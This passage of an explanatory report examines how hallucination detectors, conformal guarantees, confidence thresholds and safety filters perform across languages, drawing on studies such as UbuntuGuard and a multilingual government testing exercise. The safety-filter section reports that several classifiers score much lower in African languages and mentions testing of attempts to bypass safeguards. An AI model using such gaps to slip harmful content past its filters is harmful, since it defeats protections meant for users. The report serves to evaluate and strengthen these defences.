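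A guarantee can also hold when most automatic labels are wrong, if it counts errors as a share of all inputs. Vangala and Navya guarantee that at most 10% of all inputs will receive a wrong automatic label. Their classifier was not trained on Oromo, and with the shared threshold it automatically labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets. Only 33.8% of those labels were correct, about what guessing among three sentiments would give, but the guarantee still held because the wrong labels made up only 6% of all Oromo tweets.

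Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied groups of exam questions defined by topic and difficulty rather than language. When they changed the mix of groups after setting a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the permitted limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for the groups prevented this in their two main comparisons, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

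### When the assumption fails, and when the guarantee is useless

Separate thresholds help only if the labelled examples resemble what users will send. Vangala and Navya also set thresholds on the official development set of tweets and tested them on the official test set. The resulting prediction sets contained the correct sentiment for 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets, compared with 90% when the same data was split at random. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a similar failure with generated text. The share of factual output could fall below the target when a threshold set on claims written by GPT-4 was applied to claims written by a small Qwen model. A threshold set on translated exam questions may therefore not hold for the questions that Amharic speakers type into a chatbot.

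The same method can give a hallucination detector a guarantee. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to turn a truthfulness probe's scores into sets of labels, where more than one label signals uncertainty. A company could also collect 99 Amharic answers known to be false and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest detector score. If new false answers are exchangeable with these, the detector will catch at least 90% of them on average.

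That guarantee would hold even for a detector that guesses at random, but it would also flag about 90% of the true answers. Any guarantee on the share of false answers caught therefore needs to be reported with the share of true answers withheld.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) shows how a guarantee can hold without being of much use. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters answered multiple-choice medical questions, and a separate threshold for each model and language determined which options went into each answer set. In every case, the sets contained the correct option about as often as intended. But with a target of 90%, Qwen2.5's sets contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while those of the Arabic-focused Jais contained 86% and 89%. Random sets would have to contain 90%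 of the options to meet the target, so the Jais sets gave users almost no information. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap may not be due to language.

### How many labelled answers a claim needs

A detector with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n false answers in a test. This chance falls below 5% once m exceeds about 3/n, so if the detector catches them all, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 5% for 60 false answers and 1% for 300. Salem and colleagues likewise note that their own result of no violations in 500 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

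Here n is the number of false answers, not of all answers. To find 300 false answers in the constructed example, the company would have to label about 3,000 answers in English but only 600 in the second language. To limit the share of wrong answers among those delivered, it should instead check a random sample of delivered answers. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would put that share below 1%.

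Most tests find misses, and one miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If a detector catches 80 of 100 false answers, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Testing more languages also increases the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong. For 20 limits to all hold with 95% confidence, the 3 in the formula has to become 6, so each language needs twice as many labelled answers to keep the same limit.

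Conformal prediction needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease prediction, gives a minimum of 19 cases per group for an error rate of 5%. With 19 cases, the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets, but a particular set can give a much higher error rate. Vangala and Navya measured this variation with a 90% target. The standard deviation between random samples was 6 percentage points with 20 labels per language, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. They recommend 100 to 200 labels, but with 100, about one language in six would fall below 87%.

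### One threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested self-evaluation with one threshold for all languages on commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The researchers gave the models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, such as "hey siri what's the time", in each of 51 languages. They asked what the user wanted, and the models returned a probability for each of a fixed set of options. If the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, the system acted on it. Otherwise it passed the request to a person.

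For the request about the time, OpenAI's model chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Only the English request passed the threshold. Across all requests, the system handled 59% automatically in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. All three models handled more requests automatically in English than in any of the other 50 languages.

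Here, speakers of languages other than English mostly received less service, whereas the second language in the constructed example received too many wrong answers. At most 8.2% of the automatically handled requests were wrong in any language, but 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person although the model had the right answer, compared with 22% in English. The problem did not show up in the expected calibration error of OpenAI's model, which stayed within 1.8 points of the English value in every language.

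The harm depends on the task. When the same OpenAI model judged how two sentences are logically related, up to 29% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong, with the highest rate in Urdu. A company can't assume that a shared threshold will be conservative in every language.

### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Some systems use confidence to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this with three pairs of open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They pooled the questions in all four languages and passed on the half with the lowest confidence. They averaged the results over three tasks and the three model pairs.

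| Language | Questions passed to the larger model | Accuracy with one pooled ranking | Accuracy with half passed on in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is most clearly disadvantaged, since it gets less help from the larger models. This seems reasonable, because the small models already make fewer mistakes in English. On reading comprehension, for example, the small Qwen3 model answered 72% of the questions correctly in English and 43% in Hindi. The system passed 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones to a larger model.

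Using confidence to decide which questions go to a larger model did not always send more help to the languages that needed it. On the same task, the small Gemma 3 model was right 50% of the time in English and 37% in Bangla, but the system sent fewer questions to the larger model in Bangla (45%) than in English (50%). Confidence was also a less accurate guide to which questions to send in languages other than English. For Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the AUROC for finding errors that the larger model would correct was 78.5 in English and between 62 and 65 in the other languages.

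On harder questions about knowledge and reasoning, the average AUROC was 51, barely above the 50 expected from chance. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63 to 86% of the time. Declining to answer the same share of questions in every language would not fix this, because the confidence scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Safety filters in African languages

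Companies also place safety filters around their models. These classifiers look for harmful or forbidden content rather than false answers, but they raise the same question of whether protection in English extends to other languages. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues started with English questions written by 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote rules for how an assistant should respond, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. The researchers machine-translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages and removed translations with low quality scores.

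They tested eight safety filters and seven general models. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
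| DeepSeek 3.1 671B (general model) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

Nearly every model does worse outside English, and a high English score does not guarantee a good one in other languages. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scores 95 in English but 52 when both the rules and the conversation are in an African language. If half of the conversations break the rules, a filter that flags everything would score 67. Keeping the rules in English is an easy change that raises gpt-oss-safeguard's score to 81, though DynaGuard does better with translated rules.

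Translation errors may account for part of the drop. Some of the test sets are also small. With everything translated, the error rate was highest in Nyanja, at 44%, among the ten languages, but that test set has only 39 conversations, so the standard error for a single model would be about 8 percentage points.

A claim to support many languages may rest on much narrower tests. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small safety filter on 13 languages and describe it as supporting 100. Their detailed results cover 11 low-resource languages that were not in the training data. The larger version averages an F1 between 83 and 86 on these, compared with 86 in English, but the tests are machine translations of English ones. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set with safety labels that reflect local norms, the same filter scores 57. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits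 what their results can show.

### What developers and governments test

Government testing has focused on models' answers. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues report on tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices. Singapore's institute led the work, which tested two open models on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

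In this exercise, the network also compared a language-model judge with human annotators in each language and concluded that people still need to check the judge's verdicts. The judge scored the test and was not a detector protecting users. Annotators noted more hallucinations and gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but the network did not test whether a detector would catch them. The network's third exercise, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents.

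Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, goes further on detectors. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) points out that weaker safety outside English could come from the model, the classifiers around it or both, and recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also recommends checking judges in each language and reporting results by language instead of as one overall score. The recommendations are not binding and do not cover hallucinations.

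According to the Frontier Model Forum, the International AI Safety Report describes multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area and calls for tests that work across languages. This is a research priority, not a standard that detectors must meet.

Developers' system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests, can include scores in many languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A reader's summary in the Hacker News discussion *System Card* lists scores of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests of knowledge. Another comment there says that Fable 5 has classifiers that block high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity. The scores show that the model knows a great deal in other languages, but they do not measure how well the classifiers work in those languages.

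The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for the specific groups of people the system is meant for. The article on accuracy and robustness does not mention languages, so it does not explicitly require a separate accuracy figure for each one. Many general chatbots also fall outside the high-risk category.

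### Four options and their costs

Setting a threshold for each language makes differences between languages visible. It requires labelled answers and a way to identify the language, which is harder for low-resource languages and for mixed text such as Hinglish. Separate thresholds correct for scores that run higher or lower in some languages, but they don't help where the detector is poor at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors among the requests handled automatically, the share of requests handled this way was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language.

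About half of those thresholds exceeded 5% errors on new requests, as expected when a threshold only just meets the limit on the labelled ones. A stricter procedure accepts a threshold only if it meets the limit with 90% confidence. With 300 labels per language, this procedure found an acceptable threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's model, it succeeded in only 18% of cases even with 500 labels.

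**Translating into English first** needs no labels in the new language and can improve both the answers and the scores. In the constructed example, suppose translation cuts the share of wrong answers in the second language from 50% to 25%, and the English threshold then works as it does in English. The share of wrong answers among those delivered would fall from 36% to 6.6%.

When Yao and colleagues translated the Swahili requests into English, the share that OpenAI's model handled automatically rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as for the English requests. The Swahili requests had originally been written in English, which may have made them easy to translate back. But translation also raised accuracy on requests that native speakers had written in five African languages, by 5 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

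Translation works less well where the translator is weak. After translation, Khmer had the lowest share of automatically handled requests with all three models. In Swahili, errors among the handled requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1% with OpenAI's model. Translating a finished answer creates another problem for a probe, which would read the activations for the translation instead of those from when the model wrote the answer.

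**Abstaining more often** can reduce errors in the delivered answers to almost any level if the detector has some signal, but speakers of the weaker language then get fewer answers. Vangala and Navya had to send about 85% of Amharic and Xitsonga tweets to human reviewers to meet their guarantee, which is realistic only if enough people who read those languages are available. Giving a reviewer several options may not be fair either. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomized trials in which sets of options with equal guarantees for every group led to unequal results when people used them to make decisions.

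**Limiting claims to tested languages** is the cheapest option and can be combined with the other three. For each language, a company could publish the share of delivered answers that are wrong, the share of true answers withheld and the number of answers it checked. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar compromise for its own tests: full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones.

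A narrower claim doesn't protect anyone by itself. People will keep asking questions in Sepedi even if the company hasn't tested the detector in that language, and the company may leave a language off its list to avoid paying for labelled answers. It could at least warn users in Sepedi that the detector is untested in their language, so they know not to rely on it. If it finds the risk too high, it could withhold answers to medical or legal questions in Sepedi until it has enough labelled answers to measure the detector's errors.
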